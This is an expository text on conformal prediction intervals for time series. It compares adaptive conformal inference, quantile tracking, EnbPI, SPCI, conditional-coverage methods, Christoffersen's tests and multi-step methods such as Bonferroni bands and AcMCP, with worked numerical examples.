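With a 90% target and η = 20 units, a hit narrows the interval by 2 units on each side and a miss widens it by 18. Unlike ACI, this rule never produces an infinite interval after a run of misses. If no forecast error exceeds 600 units, coverage over 500 forecasts differs from 90% by at most (600 + 20)/(20 × 500), or 6.2 percentage points. The forecaster needs the 600-unit limit only to calculate this bound, not to run the method. But a fixed step can be far too small after errors have grown. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes the common remedy of multiplying the step by the range of recent scores.

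Error integration adds a correction that depends on the total number of excess misses so far. The correction is small at first but becomes large enough to force a hit once the total passes a limit. Too many hits have the opposite effect. If the limit grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, long-run coverage converges to the target even when scores are unbounded. With unbounded scores, however, the correction must be able to make the interval infinite, which quantile tracking had prevented.

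Scorecasting uses a second model to predict the next score's quantile, so the interval can widen before a miss instead of after it. The second model might learn that errors in electricity demand forecasts are larger at certain times of day. For COVID-19 deaths in California, the second model used earlier errors from all 50 states, since most of them went through the winter wave of 2020–21 at about the same time. With error integration, the long-run guarantee holds for any second model with suitably bounded output, even a useless one, so the guarantee is not evidence that the second model helps.

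### How strict should the long-run guarantee be?

Over 10,000 independent forecasts, the hit rate of perfect 90% intervals varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) with a step size of γ = 0.05 keeps the hit rate within 0.19 points of the target over the same number of forecasts. To stay that close, it has to compensate for chance variation, which makes some intervals too wide and others too narrow.

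Gui and colleagues study how a guarantee for every possible sequence affects coverage when the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution. They consider methods that keep the hit rate within κT^(−β) of the target for every sequence, where a larger β means a stricter guarantee, and add up the differences between realised coverage and the target over T forecasts of independent data. For the best possible method, this total grows like √T if β is at most 1/2, the same rate as for split conformal prediction without any long-run guarantee. If β is larger, the total grows like T^β. A forecaster can therefore protect against arbitrary changes without making this total grow at a faster rate, but only if the permitted error shrinks no faster than 1/√T.

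Gui and colleagues' method achieves the best rate by issuing split conformal intervals until the number of misses is about to leave the permitted range. With β = 1/2, κ = 1/2 and a 90% target, the range after 100 forecasts is 5 to 15 misses. If a miss on the hundredth forecast would be the sixteenth, the forecaster issues an infinite interval. If a hit would leave the total at four, the forecaster issues an empty one. ACI with decaying steps and the same β accumulates a total of order T^(3/4), compared with √T for their method. This comparison applies only to data whose distribution never changes. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep intervals informative during drift while enforcing the long-run limit.

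Liang and colleagues assume that observations are independent but that their distribution may jump or drift, so they give up protection against arbitrary sequences. Their method tests for changes in the distribution and updates the calibration set when it detects one. For scores from a pretrained model, they bound the total difference between realised coverage and the target, and show that the bound's rate is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. This guarantee is closer to what a user wants from each interval than a correct long-run average. But because it requires independence, it doesn't cover errors that both drift and depend on one another.

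*Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (Du, Luo and Aickelin, 2026) adds two terms to quantile tracking to try to reduce the swings. One makes the adjustment larger when the latest score is far from the current threshold. The other works against it, based on how the latest score compares with the ordinary quantile of recent scores. The bound on the long-run error then includes a constant that doesn't shrink as forecasts accumulate, so the method no longer has a proof that long-run coverage converges to the target. Du and colleagues deliberately accept this in exchange for stability and argue that the constant is far larger than the actual bias.

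### Re-estimating the distribution of errors

EnbPI, short for ensemble batch prediction intervals, keeps the fitted models but updates the errors that set the width. Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, designed it to use all the training data without refitting during the forecasts:

1. Draw random samples of the training data, in blocks if the data are dependent, and fit a model to each. Between 20 and 50 models are usually enough.
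2. For each training observation, average the forecasts of the models whose samples did not include it, and record the error.
3. Forecast the next value by combining the models, and add a lower and an upper quantile of the recorded errors. For a 90% interval these could be the 3% and 93% points, or whichever such pair is closest together.
4. When new outcomes arrive, add their errors to the record and drop the oldest ones.

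A moving window is a special case of weighting, with a weight of 1 inside the window and 0 outside it. In the example where the standard deviation doubles, a window of 100 errors contains only new ones 100 steps after the change. From then on, the result from Barber and colleagues guarantees full coverage again, provided the forecaster was fitted to separate data, its errors are independent, and the interval uses the conformal ranking.

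Xu and Xie's own guarantee for EnbPI is different. They assume that each outcome is the sum of an unknown function of the predictors and a random error, and that the errors within the window are independent with the same distribution. Coverage, given the predictors, then differs from 1 − α by at most

12√(ln(16T)/T) + 4(L + 1)(δ^(2/3) + δ),

where T is the number of errors in the window, L limits how steeply the cumulative error distribution can rise, and δ limits how far the forecasts are from the true function. The bound tends to zero only if δ does, so the forecaster must be consistent, meaning that its forecasts approach the true function as data accumulate. A model that keeps overfitting or omits an important predictor doesn't meet this condition.

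The bound has no practical value at ordinary sample sizes. Even with a perfect forecaster and 500 errors, the first term alone is 161 percentage points, and bringing it below 5 points takes about 950,000 errors. Xu and Xie have similar results for dependent errors, but under strong mixing the first term shrinks more slowly, roughly like T^(−1/3). They also assume a common error distribution throughout the window, so the theorem doesn't apply while the window contains errors from both before and after a change.

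*Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) introduced SPCI, which also uses the order of the errors. EnbPI treats the errors in its window as an unordered collection, although a large error today often means a large one is likely tomorrow. SPCI fits a quantile regression, typically a random forest, to predict the quantiles of the next error from the latest ones. It refits this regression at every step and adds the predicted quantiles to the forecast. SPCI would reduce to split conformal prediction if the regression did not use the latest errors and stayed fixed over time.

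As in the previous section, predicting the next error from the last one could more than halve the interval width when φ = 0.9. An accurate quantile model would also keep coverage correct after both small and large errors. But the model has to learn how the next error depends on the last from a limited record, and poor quantile estimates lead directly to wrong coverage. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) describes SPCI's guarantee as asymptotic and dependent on consistent quantile estimates. In the paper's benchmark, both SPCI and EnbPI fell short of 90% coverage.

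### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| Method | Main assumption | Coverage promised |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Exchangeable scores | Marginal, at least 1 − α at any sample size |
| Split conformal on a stable series | Stationarity and a known limit on dependence | Marginal, less a calculable loss |
| Weights that favor recent errors | Weights fixed in advance; a known limit on change for a numerical guarantee | Marginal, less a loss that depends on the change |
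| Weights for shifted inputs | Known shift; unchanged relationship between inputs and outcome | Marginal, at least 1 − α at any sample size |
| ACI with a fixed step | None | Long-run, with error of order 1/T |
| Quantile tracking with a fixed step | Bounded scores | Long-run, with error of order 1/T |
| Quantile tracking with decaying steps | Bounded scores; for convergence at each date, independent draws from one distribution | Long-run; also realised coverage in the limit |
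| Conformal PID control | A suitable integration rule | Long-run, in the limit |
| Split conformal with forced hits and misses | None for long-run coverage; independent draws from one distribution for realised coverage | Long-run, within a chosen limit; also realised coverage close to 1 − α on average over time |
| Drift detection | Independent data; pretrained scores or a stable fitting method | Realised, close to 1 − α on average over time if changes are limited |
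| EnbPI | Stable error distribution, limited dependence, consistent forecaster | Conditional on the predictors, in the limit |
| SPCI | Limited dependence and consistent estimates of the error quantiles | Conditional on recent errors, in the limit |

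## Does 90% on average mean 90% today?

Suppose one quarter in nine falls in a recession, and a manufacturer's 90% intervals cover 95% of outcomes in calm quarters but only 50% in recessions. Average coverage is

8/9 × 95% + 1/9 × 50% = 90%.

The intervals cover 90% of outcomes on average, but only 50% in recessions. If the errors are normal and the intervals have a fixed width, these figures mean that the standard deviation of the errors is 2.9 times as large in recessions as in calm quarters.

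Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Distributional conformal prediction*, sorted daily US stock market returns from 1926 to 2021 into 20 groups by the market's volatility over the previous 22 days. Conformal intervals of nearly constant width covered more than 90% of returns when volatility was low, but coverage dropped to around 50% when volatility was high.

Conditional coverage can be poor even when conditions have no effect on the outcome. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, give the example of a predictor x and an outcome y that are independent standard normal variables. The smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of cases is a circle with radius 2.15. The circle's vertical slice at each x gives a prediction interval for y, which covers 97% of outcomes when x is 0, 56% when x is 2, and none when x is beyond 2.15. A method that minimizes the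 region's area therefore does so by covering fewer outcomes under rare conditions.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage in every condition

Some methods address this by guaranteeing 90% coverage for every value of the predictors, whatever the distribution of the data. They are useless, because a finite sample provides no information about what happens very close to a value that has not occurred before.

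Suppose the manufacturer has 100 independent past cases and wants an interval for a 31.4-degree day. Consider a range of temperatures around 31.4 so narrow that only one day in 10,000 falls inside it.

1. Imagine two worlds that are identical outside this range. In the first, sales inside the range behave as they do at nearby temperatures. In the second, they are spread evenly over a million units.
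2. The guarantee has to hold in both worlds. In the second, intervals for days inside the range must therefore span at least 900,000 units on average.
3. With probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99%, none of the 100 past cases falls inside the range. The data then give no clue as to which world the forecaster is in.
4. The average length in the first world must therefore be at least 890,000 units, even though sales there are perfectly ordinary.

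The million was arbitrary, so the same argument works for any number, and the expected length must be infinite.

Vovk proved that a method with this guarantee gives an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α at almost every predictor value with zero probability of recurring exactly. The forecaster with the ten-sided die from the first section, who issues an infinite interval nine times in ten, therefore does as well as anyone can. Lei and Wasserman proved a closely related result. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar limits for inference on the conditional mean and median.

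*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines a weaker guarantee, correct coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to get this is to limit misses to a share αδ of all cases, because they then make up at most α of the cases in any such group. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of cases, a forecaster can issue 99% intervals. With normal errors, these are 57% wider than 90% intervals, and they need at least 99 calibration errors instead of nine.

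Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee covers every possible group, however arbitrary. A forecaster can do better by restricting the groups, for example to cases within some distance of a given point. With few predictors and enough data, the intervals can then be almost as narrow as if the forecaster knew the distribution of the errors. With more than twice as many predictors as observations, this restriction doesn't help.

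A forecaster can also get around the original result by assuming a model. Vovk notes that useful intervals with exact conditional coverage exist for linear regression with normal errors. If the predictor takes values that recur, such as the season of the year, the forecaster can instead use only past cases with the same value.

### Separate calibration for each group

Calibrating by group extends this second approach. The forecaster sorts the calibration errors into groups that do not overlap and ranks the next error only against those from its own group. If the data are exchangeable, coverage is at least 90% within each group at any sample size. Vovk's motivating example was a method with a 5% error rate overall that errs for 10% of men and no women. He remarks that both men and women could be unhappy with calling 5% the probability of error.

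This approach needs a lot of data. A 90% interval requires at least nine errors from the group, and collecting nine recession errors takes about 81 quarters, or 20 years. Setting the upper and lower limits separately requires 19 errors, which take about 43 years to collect. With nine errors, realised coverage also has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so one manufacturer's recession intervals could easily cover only 80% of outcomes.

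The forecaster also has to know which group applies when making the forecast, but people often recognize a recession only months after it begins. Errors from a single recession may also depend on one another, which weakens the guarantee as earlier sections described.

For continuous predictors, Lei and Wasserman divide the range into cells and calibrate within each. This guarantees 90% coverage on average over each cell, but not at each point in it. Coverage at each point also approaches 90% if the cells shrink at a suitable rate as data accumulate and the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with the predictors. The smoothness assumption rules out the second world in the argument above, where sales suddenly behave differently in a tiny range of predictor values.

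### Widths that follow current conditions

Instead of defining groups, a forecaster can let the interval's width vary with an estimate of current uncertainty. The simplest way is to scale the errors by estimated volatility, as described earlier. This still guarantees 90% coverage only on average, but coverage will also be 90% in both calm quarters and recessions if the volatility estimates are accurate and the scaled errors have the same distribution in both.

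An imperfect volatility estimate removes only part of the problem. Suppose the forecaster believes errors are twice as large in recessions, when they are 2.9 times as large. With a large calibration set, coverage is 92% in calm quarters and 77% in recessions. This is much better than 95% and 50%, but the average is 90% in both cases, so the improvement wouldn't show up in the overall hit rate.

#### Conformalized quantile regression

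Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, fit the 5% and 95% quantiles on one part of the data and correct both limits with the calibration set. Each calibration score is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the fitted limits or, if it falls inside, minus its distance to the nearer limit. Both limits then move outwards by q, the ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score.

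Suppose the fitted limits are 860 and 1,140 in calm quarters, and 650 and 1,350 in turbulent ones. If the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 12, the intervals become 848 to 1,152 and 638 to 1,362. If it is −12, each limit moves inward by 12 instead.

For exchangeable data, the usual guarantee of 90% average coverage holds however bad the quantile estimator is. In Romano and colleagues' experiments, neural network intervals could fall well short of their stated coverage before the correction, while random forest intervals were often too wide. In one simulation with changing volatility and outliers, all the conformal methods covered about 91% of outcomes. The average width was 2.91 for fixed-width intervals, 2.86 for intervals scaled by estimated error size, and 1.99 for conformalized quantile regression.

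The correction q is the same absolute amount in all conditions. If the fitted limits are too narrow mainly in recessions, q makes intervals wider than necessary in calm quarters and still leaves them too narrow in recessions.

#### Distributional conformal prediction

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the correction to percentiles instead of the outcome's units. The forecaster estimates the whole distribution of the outcome given the predictors, then records the percentile at which each calibration outcome falls. The score is the distance of that percentile from 0.5. If the estimated distribution is right, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both calm and turbulent quarters.

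Suppose the forecast distribution is normal, with a standard deviation of 91 units in calm quarters and 243 in turbulent ones. Its 5% and 95% points each lie 150 units from the center in calm quarters and 400 in turbulent ones. If the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 0.48 instead of 0.45, the forecaster uses the 2% and 98% points. This correction moves each end of the interval out by 37 units in calm quarters, to 187 from the center, and by 99 in turbulent ones, to 499.

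The exact guarantee is again 90% coverage on average for exchangeable data. For time series, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that average coverage approaches 90% in long, stable series if the estimated distribution converges, even to a wrong one. If the estimate converges to the true distribution, coverage given the predictors also approaches 90%. A second version of the method looks for the shortest interval, which in one skewed example starts at the 0.7th percentile instead of the 5th.

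On the stock returns, distributional conformal prediction with quantile regression, conformalized quantile regression and simple volatility scaling all had close to 90% coverage at every level of volatility. Distributional conformal prediction fell short at high volatility when it used a different estimator of the distribution. The methods differed more clearly on the hourly wages of 29,217 US workers, where coverage varied more from worker to worker with scaled errors than with methods that estimated quantiles or the whole distribution. The choice of score thus seems to matter less when conditions mainly affect the spread of the outcome, as they do for stock returns.

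#### Errors from similar periods

Jin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, estimate current uncertainty from the past periods that most resemble the present one. They take an upper and a lower quantile of the errors in those periods and multiply both by a single factor that would have given the target coverage on the calibration set. They need this factor because quantiles from a few periods are unstable, and similar periods may still have different errors. Their bound applies to average coverage, and it is close to 90% only if the distribution of the scaled errors stays stable between calibration and use.

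### Guarantees for a chosen family of shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, let the forecaster choose the conditions in which coverage must be right. They start from the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − α in every condition if, and only if,

E[f(X) × (hit − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f of the predictors X, where "hit" is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Requiring this for all functions is impossible in any useful way. Requiring it only for a constant f gives average coverage. Gibbs and colleagues require it for all weighted sums of a few chosen functions, such as a constant, an indicator for recessions and an indicator for winter.

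The method combines quantile regression with the test inversion used in full conformal prediction:

1. Propose a value for next quarter's sales, compute its score, and add it to the calibration scores.
2. Fit a 90% quantile regression of all these scores on the chosen functions.
3. Keep the proposed value if its score is no larger than the fitted limit for next quarter's conditions.

In quantile regression, when the cases are weighted by the values of any one function in the regression, the weighted sum of (hit − 0.9) over all the cases is zero, apart from a small error from scores that lie exactly on the fitted limit. The new case enters the fit in the same way as the others, so its weighted value of (hit − 0.9) is also close to zero on average.

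For independent draws from one distribution, coverage is then at least 90% in each chosen group, and the groups may overlap. If the scores have continuous distributions, coverage in a group exceeds 90% by at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of cases).

With three groups (all quarters, recessions and winters) and 179 calibration quarters, coverage in recessions can exceed 90% by at most 3/(180 × 1/9), or 15 points. It could therefore reach 100%, with intervals that are far too wide. With 1,799 quarters, the limit is 1.5 points. A randomized version of the method has exactly 90% coverage at any sample size.

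The guarantee also holds when the frequency of each condition changes. If recessions become three times as common, the fixed-width intervals at the start of this section cover only 80% of outcomes on average. The method from Gibbs and colleagues still covers at least 90%, and the forecaster doesn't have to know the new frequency, whereas using the weighting methods in the previous section meant knowing the size of the shift in advance. But the relationship between conditions and outcomes must stay the same, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a type of recession that the chosen functions don't describe.

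For richer families of functions, the regression would fit every score perfectly and the intervals would be infinite, so Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty. Coverage is then no longer guaranteed to be 90% under each shift, but the forecaster can estimate how far it is from 90%.

In the experiments of *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the method produced prediction sets significantly larger than optimal, partly because of its stronger guarantee. Ordinary quantile regression on the same functions is simpler, but it is fitted without the new case. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, its coverage fell noticeably short of 90% with one function for every 10 or 20 observations.

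### Separate guarantees for upper and lower misses

An interval can also have the right overall coverage but miss too often on the side where errors cost more. A manufacturer that loses far more from empty shelves than from surplus stock may want sales to exceed the upper limit only 1% of the time, and accept sales below the lower limit 9% of the time. A standard 90% interval doesn't guarantee this split, because all its misses could be above the upper limit.

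Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, calibrate the two limits separately. The forecaster chooses a permitted share of misses α⁻ below the interval and α⁺ above it. Each limit comes from its own ranking of signed scores, and the interval is everything between them. For exchangeable data,

P(Y < lower limit) ≤ α⁻ and P(Y > upper limit) ≤ α⁺

at any sample size, so total coverage is at least 1 − α⁻ − α⁺. Romano and colleagues had already calibrated the two sides separately for quantile regression in 2019. Cuonzo and Deliu treat several kinds of score in the same way and add a version for time series, which runs the adaptive updating of the previous section separately for each limit. That version controls only the long-run share of misses on each side.

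In a simulation of independent outcomes with a long lower tail, standard conformal intervals covered 90.5% of outcomes, close to the 90% target, but nearly all the misses fell below the interval. With separate limits for each side, 4.8% of outcomes fell below the interval and 4.1% above. The average width rose 15%, from 2.29 to 2.63.

One version of the quantile score assigns zero to every outcome that does not cross a limit, so the correction can widen an interval but never narrow it. With this version, no outcomes in the same simulation fell above the interval, and the average width rose to 3.36.

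Cuonzo and Deliu also forecast daily returns on three exchange-traded funds, including a volatile leveraged one, over periods that included the market shock of 2020. They aimed for 10% of returns to fall below the lower limit, but more than 10% did with both a standard volatility model and ordinary two-sided conformal intervals. Separate calibration came closest to the target.

A strict limit on one side requires a lot of data. Limiting outcomes above the interval to 1% requires at least 99 calibration errors, while a 9% limit below it requires only 11. The guarantee is also an average over conditions, so a 5% chance of a shortage could mean 2% in calm quarters and 29% in recessions.

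### Christoffersen's tests

The guarantees above come from proofs that precede any forecasts, whereas Christoffersen's 1998 tests check a record of past intervals, whatever method produced them. If every one-step interval has exactly 90% coverage given everything known at the time, earlier misses don't help predict the next one, so misses are independent, each with probability 10%. Christoffersen tests the miss rate and the independence separately, then together.

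Suppose a forecaster has issued 91 quarterly intervals. The first was a hit and serves only as a starting point. The other 90 cover 80 calm quarters with four isolated misses, and two recessions of five quarters each. The first recession began with three misses in a row and the second with two. Counting what followed each hit and each miss gives this table:

| Previous quarter | Hit | Miss | Miss rate |
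|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 75 | 6 | 7.4% |
| Miss | 6 | 3 | 33.3% |

The first test compares the observed miss rate with α. For x misses in T forecasts, its statistic is

2 [x ln(x/(αT)) + (T − x) ln((T − x)/((1 − α)T))].

There are nine misses in 90 forecasts, exactly 10%, so the statistic is zero and the intervals pass.

The second test compares two explanations of the record. One has a single miss rate of 10%, and the other has separate rates after hits and after misses. The logarithms of their likelihoods are

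81 ln 0.9 + 9 ln 0.1 = −29.26

and

75 ln(75/81) + 6 ln(6/81) + 6 ln(6/9) + 3 ln(3/9) = −27.12.

Twice the difference is 4.28. If misses were independent, this value would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of large samples, so the test rejects independence at the 5% level.

The joint test adds the two statistics, which again gives 4.28, but its 5% threshold is 5.99 because it checks two properties at once. The intervals therefore pass, although they cover only half of outcomes in recessions. Twenty-two years of quarterly forecasts give such tests little data, and the thresholds are only approximate with nine misses.

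Grouping the quarters by a known condition can make the test much more powerful. Four misses in 80 calm quarters and five in ten recession quarters give a likelihood-ratio statistic of 12.9, far above the critical value of 3.84. But the analyst has to choose the condition before looking at the misses, or the comparison will exaggerate the evidence.

The independence test detects only a link between one quarter and the next, so it can fail to flag a method that misses every December. Neither test measures interval width. Zhai and colleagues note that in 2025 Retzlaff and co-authors developed conformal versions of such tests for average and conditional calibration.

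### Today's probability or a guaranteed average?

Forecasters disagree about which of the two kinds of coverage to aim for. Those who use explicit models, including Bayesians, want the probability for the next quarter given everything they know now. In their view, a manager in a recession has little use for an average that includes many calm quarters. Barber and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where intervals with 95% average coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25. Without assumptions, no method can give useful intervals with correct coverage in every condition, so modelers can argue that they are only stating the assumptions the task requires.

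Defenders of conformal methods reply that those assumptions are often wrong and that the model's output doesn't show when they are. The models in the forecasting competitions were also meant to describe the next few periods, and many of their intervals fell far short of their stated coverage. A guaranteed average at least limits the damage from a bad model. But this defense is weaker for time series than for exchangeable data, because the average guarantee for time series requires assumptions about dependence and change.

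The recession example shows what each side can offer. The figures in the table are for normally distributed errors and unlimited calibration data. The "flawed" model treats recession errors as twice as large as calm ones, when they are actually 2.9 times as large.

| Intervals | Calm quarters | Recessions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width, conformal | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Flawed volatility model | 90% | 74% | 88% |
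| Flawed volatility model, conformal correction | 92% | 77% | 90% |
| Correct volatility model | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The flawed model's intervals have much better coverage in recessions than the fixed-width conformal intervals, although their average coverage is wrong. Correcting the model brings the average to 90% but raises recession coverage by only three percentage points. To get close to 90% in recessions, the forecaster needs a better estimate of recession volatility, or enough forecast errors from recessions to calibrate on those alone.

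The two approaches are compatible because a conformal correction can start from any model. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that when the data follow a specified model, theory can show that conformal methods compete with model-based ones. Distributional conformal prediction, which is built on this idea, gives approximately the right probability today if the model is correct, and the right average even if the model is wrong, as long as the data are exchangeable.

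How useful the average is depends on what the user averages over. A retailer that forecasts 10,000 products with 90% intervals would have about 1,000 misses each quarter if the products' errors were unrelated, but a recession affects most products at once. With the fixed-width intervals, the retailer would have about 500 misses in a calm quarter and 5,000 in a recession.

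## How should intervals cover several steps ahead?

The chance of at least one miss also grows with the length of the planning period. Suppose a manufacturer issues an interval for sales in each of the next 12 months, and each interval has a 95% chance of containing the outcome. This 95% is the pointwise coverage. If misses are independent, the joint coverage, which is the probability that all 12 intervals contain their outcomes, is only 0.95¹² ≈ 54%, so in almost half of all years at least one month's sales fall outside the interval.

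Dependence between misses changes this figure. Joint coverage would be 95% if misses always came together and 40% if no two fell in the same year. For a random walk with normal changes it is about 79%, because a path well inside the band one month is likely to be inside it the next. The band averages 0.6 misses a year in all these cases.

Pointwise coverage is enough for a manager who places a separate order each month, but not for one who rents a warehouse for the year and needs it to be large enough every month. *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts* (Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino, 2012) gives the example of a central bank that cares more about the overall path of inflation than about an occasional fluctuation. It also discusses a looser target that permits a set number of misses. With 12 independent 95% intervals, the probability of at most one miss is 88%.

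### Bonferroni bands

The probability of at least one miss is never greater than the sum of the separate miss probabilities, however the misses depend on one another. This is Bonferroni's inequality. A forecaster who wants joint coverage of 1 − α over H dates can therefore allow each date a miss probability of α/H. Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, combine this rule with split conformal prediction for forecasters who have many series, such as the records of many patients or the sales of many shops:

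1. Fit a forecaster to some of the series and set aside m others for calibration.
2. Forecast the last H values of each calibration series and record the absolute errors.
3. For each horizon, use the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α/H)⌉-th smallest of its m errors as the half-width.

With 12 dates and α = 0.05, each interval needs a nominal coverage of 99.6%. A finite half-width requires at least H/α − 1 = 239 calibration series, compared with 19 for a single date. If errors are normal, each interval extends 2.87 standard deviations either way instead of 1.96, so the band is 46% wider.

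Stankevičiūtė and colleagues tested the rule on three medical data sets with a neural network as the forecaster and a target of 90% joint coverage.

| Data | Dates forecast | Joint coverage of separate 90% intervals | Joint coverage with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 2 | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Brain signals (EEG) | 10 | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| COVID-19 cases in UK districts | 50 | 55.5% | 89.7% |

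If misses were independent, the separate intervals would have had joint coverage of 81%, 35% and 0.5%, so misses in these data tend to occur together. The Bonferroni rule doesn't use this dependence, which is one reason its bands can be wider than necessary.

The COVID-19 result has weaker theoretical support than the other two. With 50 dates and a 90% target, the rule needs at least 499 calibration series to produce finite intervals. The test had only 100, yet its intervals were finite. If the half-width at each date was the largest calibration error for that date, the theory guarantees coverage of 100/101 at each date but only 50.5% for the whole path.

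### Coverage across series and over time

The Bonferroni guarantee treats each series as a single observation. Values within a series can depend on one another in any way, but the new series must be exchangeable with the calibration series. This is plausible for patients whom a hospital admits at different times. The guarantee is harder to use when the series cover the same dates, as the COVID-19 series did. The calibration districts supplied outcomes from the same days as the test forecasts, which a forecaster working in real time would not have had.

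The guarantee does not carry over to a single long series. Cutting monthly sales into 239 separate 12-month blocks would take 239 years of data, and successive years are not exchangeable if sales have a trend or slow cycles.

Even with many exchangeable series, the guarantee can hold while coverage differs greatly from one series to another. If the intervals always contain the outcome for 90 patients in every 100 and never do for the other ten, coverage across patients is still 90% on any given day. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence*, call this coverage across patients cross-sectional validity. They contrast it with longitudinal validity, which requires that, from some date onwards, the next interval has at least 90% coverage given that series' past.

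Lin and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can achieve longitudinal validity with useful intervals. If the data have a continuous distribution, any such method that achieves it must produce intervals with infinite expected length for almost every series. The proof resembles the argument about 31.4-degree days in the previous section. No two patients have exactly the same history, so the calibration set contains no information about what happens next to patients with a given history.

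This doesn't contradict the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, which concerns the share of intervals along the series that contain the true value, not the probability of coverage at each date. Adaptive methods also need a long record, which most patients don't have. Lin and colleagues instead use each patient's earlier values to adjust the scores. Their method keeps the cross-sectional guarantee, and it improved coverage over time in their experiments, but it offers no guarantee for each patient.

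### Why multi-step errors overlap

A forecaster with only one series has to calibrate on its past multi-step errors, and these are correlated even if the forecasts are the best possible. For a random walk, the best forecast is the current value, so the error of a four-month-ahead forecast issued in January is the sum of the random changes from February to May. The error of the forecast issued in February is the sum of the changes from March to June. The two errors share three of their four changes, so their correlation is 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 for forecasts issued two months apart, 0.25 for three months and zero for four.

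The h-step errors of the best forecaster are generally correlated up to lag h − 1, because they follow a moving average of order h − 1, or MA(h − 1). This was a standard result for stationary series. Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, show that it also holds approximately for a broad class of non-stationary autoregressions, and they bound the approximation error.

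Errors at different horizons from the same starting date are correlated too. In the random walk, the four-month error is the three-month error plus one more change, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.87.

The forecaster cannot use the overlap to improve the forecasts. In May, the latest known four-month error is that of the January forecast, which contains the changes up to May, while the error of the forecast issued in May will contain only later changes. This delay also slows any method that adjusts its intervals in response to misses, because an h-step miss can be observed only h periods after the interval is issued.

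### AcMCP

Wang and Hyndman's autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP) extends conformal PID control to several horizons. It runs quantile tracking and error integration separately for each horizon and each side of the interval, using the outcome of each h-step forecast when it arrives h periods later.

The method replaces the scorecaster with a prediction of the h-step error. This prediction combines an MA(h − 1) model of past h-step errors with a regression of the h-step error on the errors at shorter horizons from the same starting date. The shorter-horizon errors are still unknown, so the method uses its own predictions of them.

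How much this term can add is debatable. An MA(h − 1) model's forecast h steps ahead is just its mean, so if the point forecasts are unbiased and optimal, all the predicted errors should be close to zero. In an earlier version of the paper, the expected difference between AcMCP and the same method without this term was only slight. AcMCP's advantage over ordinary PID control may come largely from replacing a second forecasting model that adds noise.

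If scores are bounded, long-run coverage is at least the nominal level at each horizon, however the data change and however poor the predicted errors are. The guarantee covers neither the whole path nor any particular date. For quantile tracking alone, the earlier version bounds the gap between the miss rate and its target after n evaluated forecasts by

(B + ηh)/(ηn),

where B is the largest possible error and η is the step size. In the earlier example, with errors of at most 600 units, steps of 20 units and 500 forecasts, the bound rises from 6.2 percentage points one step ahead to 8.4 points 12 steps ahead.

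A forecaster could apply the Bonferroni rule here and give each of 12 horizons a miss rate of α/12. In the long run, at most a share α of paths would then contain a miss. But after 500 forecasts, the bound would still allow that share to exceed α by 88 percentage points, because the errors allowed at the 12 horizons add up.

#### Simulations

The first simulation used 5,000 values from a stationary autoregression and 90% intervals up to three steps ahead. Over moving windows of 500 forecasts, the coverage of AcMCP and multi-step PID control stayed close to 90%, and AcMCP's intervals were narrower. The coverage of split conformal prediction, its weighted version, adaptive conformal inference and the autoregression's own formula varied much more.

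That steadiness is weak evidence of better intervals, because the formula was essentially correct in this simulation and even perfect intervals have a hit rate that varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points over 500 independent forecasts. In a second simulation, with a nonlinear process and a neural network, AcMCP's intervals were narrower than PID control's two steps ahead but wider three steps ahead.

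#### Longer horizons

In forecasts of monthly spending in Australian restaurants, split conformal prediction, its weighted version and adaptive conformal inference all fell short of the 90% coverage target beyond five months ahead, and the shortfall grew with the horizon. AcMCP stayed closer to the target, but its intervals were wider. Wang and Hyndman also report that AcMCP did not consistently do better than an adaptive method whose step size they tuned on the test data, which forecasters can't do in practice.

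Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, compared five methods on official electricity price forecasts for New South Wales in April 2026. The table shows three of the methods, with widths and interval scores in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Method | Horizon | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 15 minutes | 90.5% | 38.4 | 58.1 |
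| PID control | 15 minutes | 89.5% | 26.2 | 44.8 |
| AcMCP | 15 minutes | 89.1% | 34.7 | 56.4 |
| Split conformal | 60 minutes | 90.7% | 67.8 | 118.2 |
| PID control | 60 minutes | 88.6% | 81.2 | 147.3 |
| AcMCP | 60 minutes | 89.0% | 60.1 | 121.4 |

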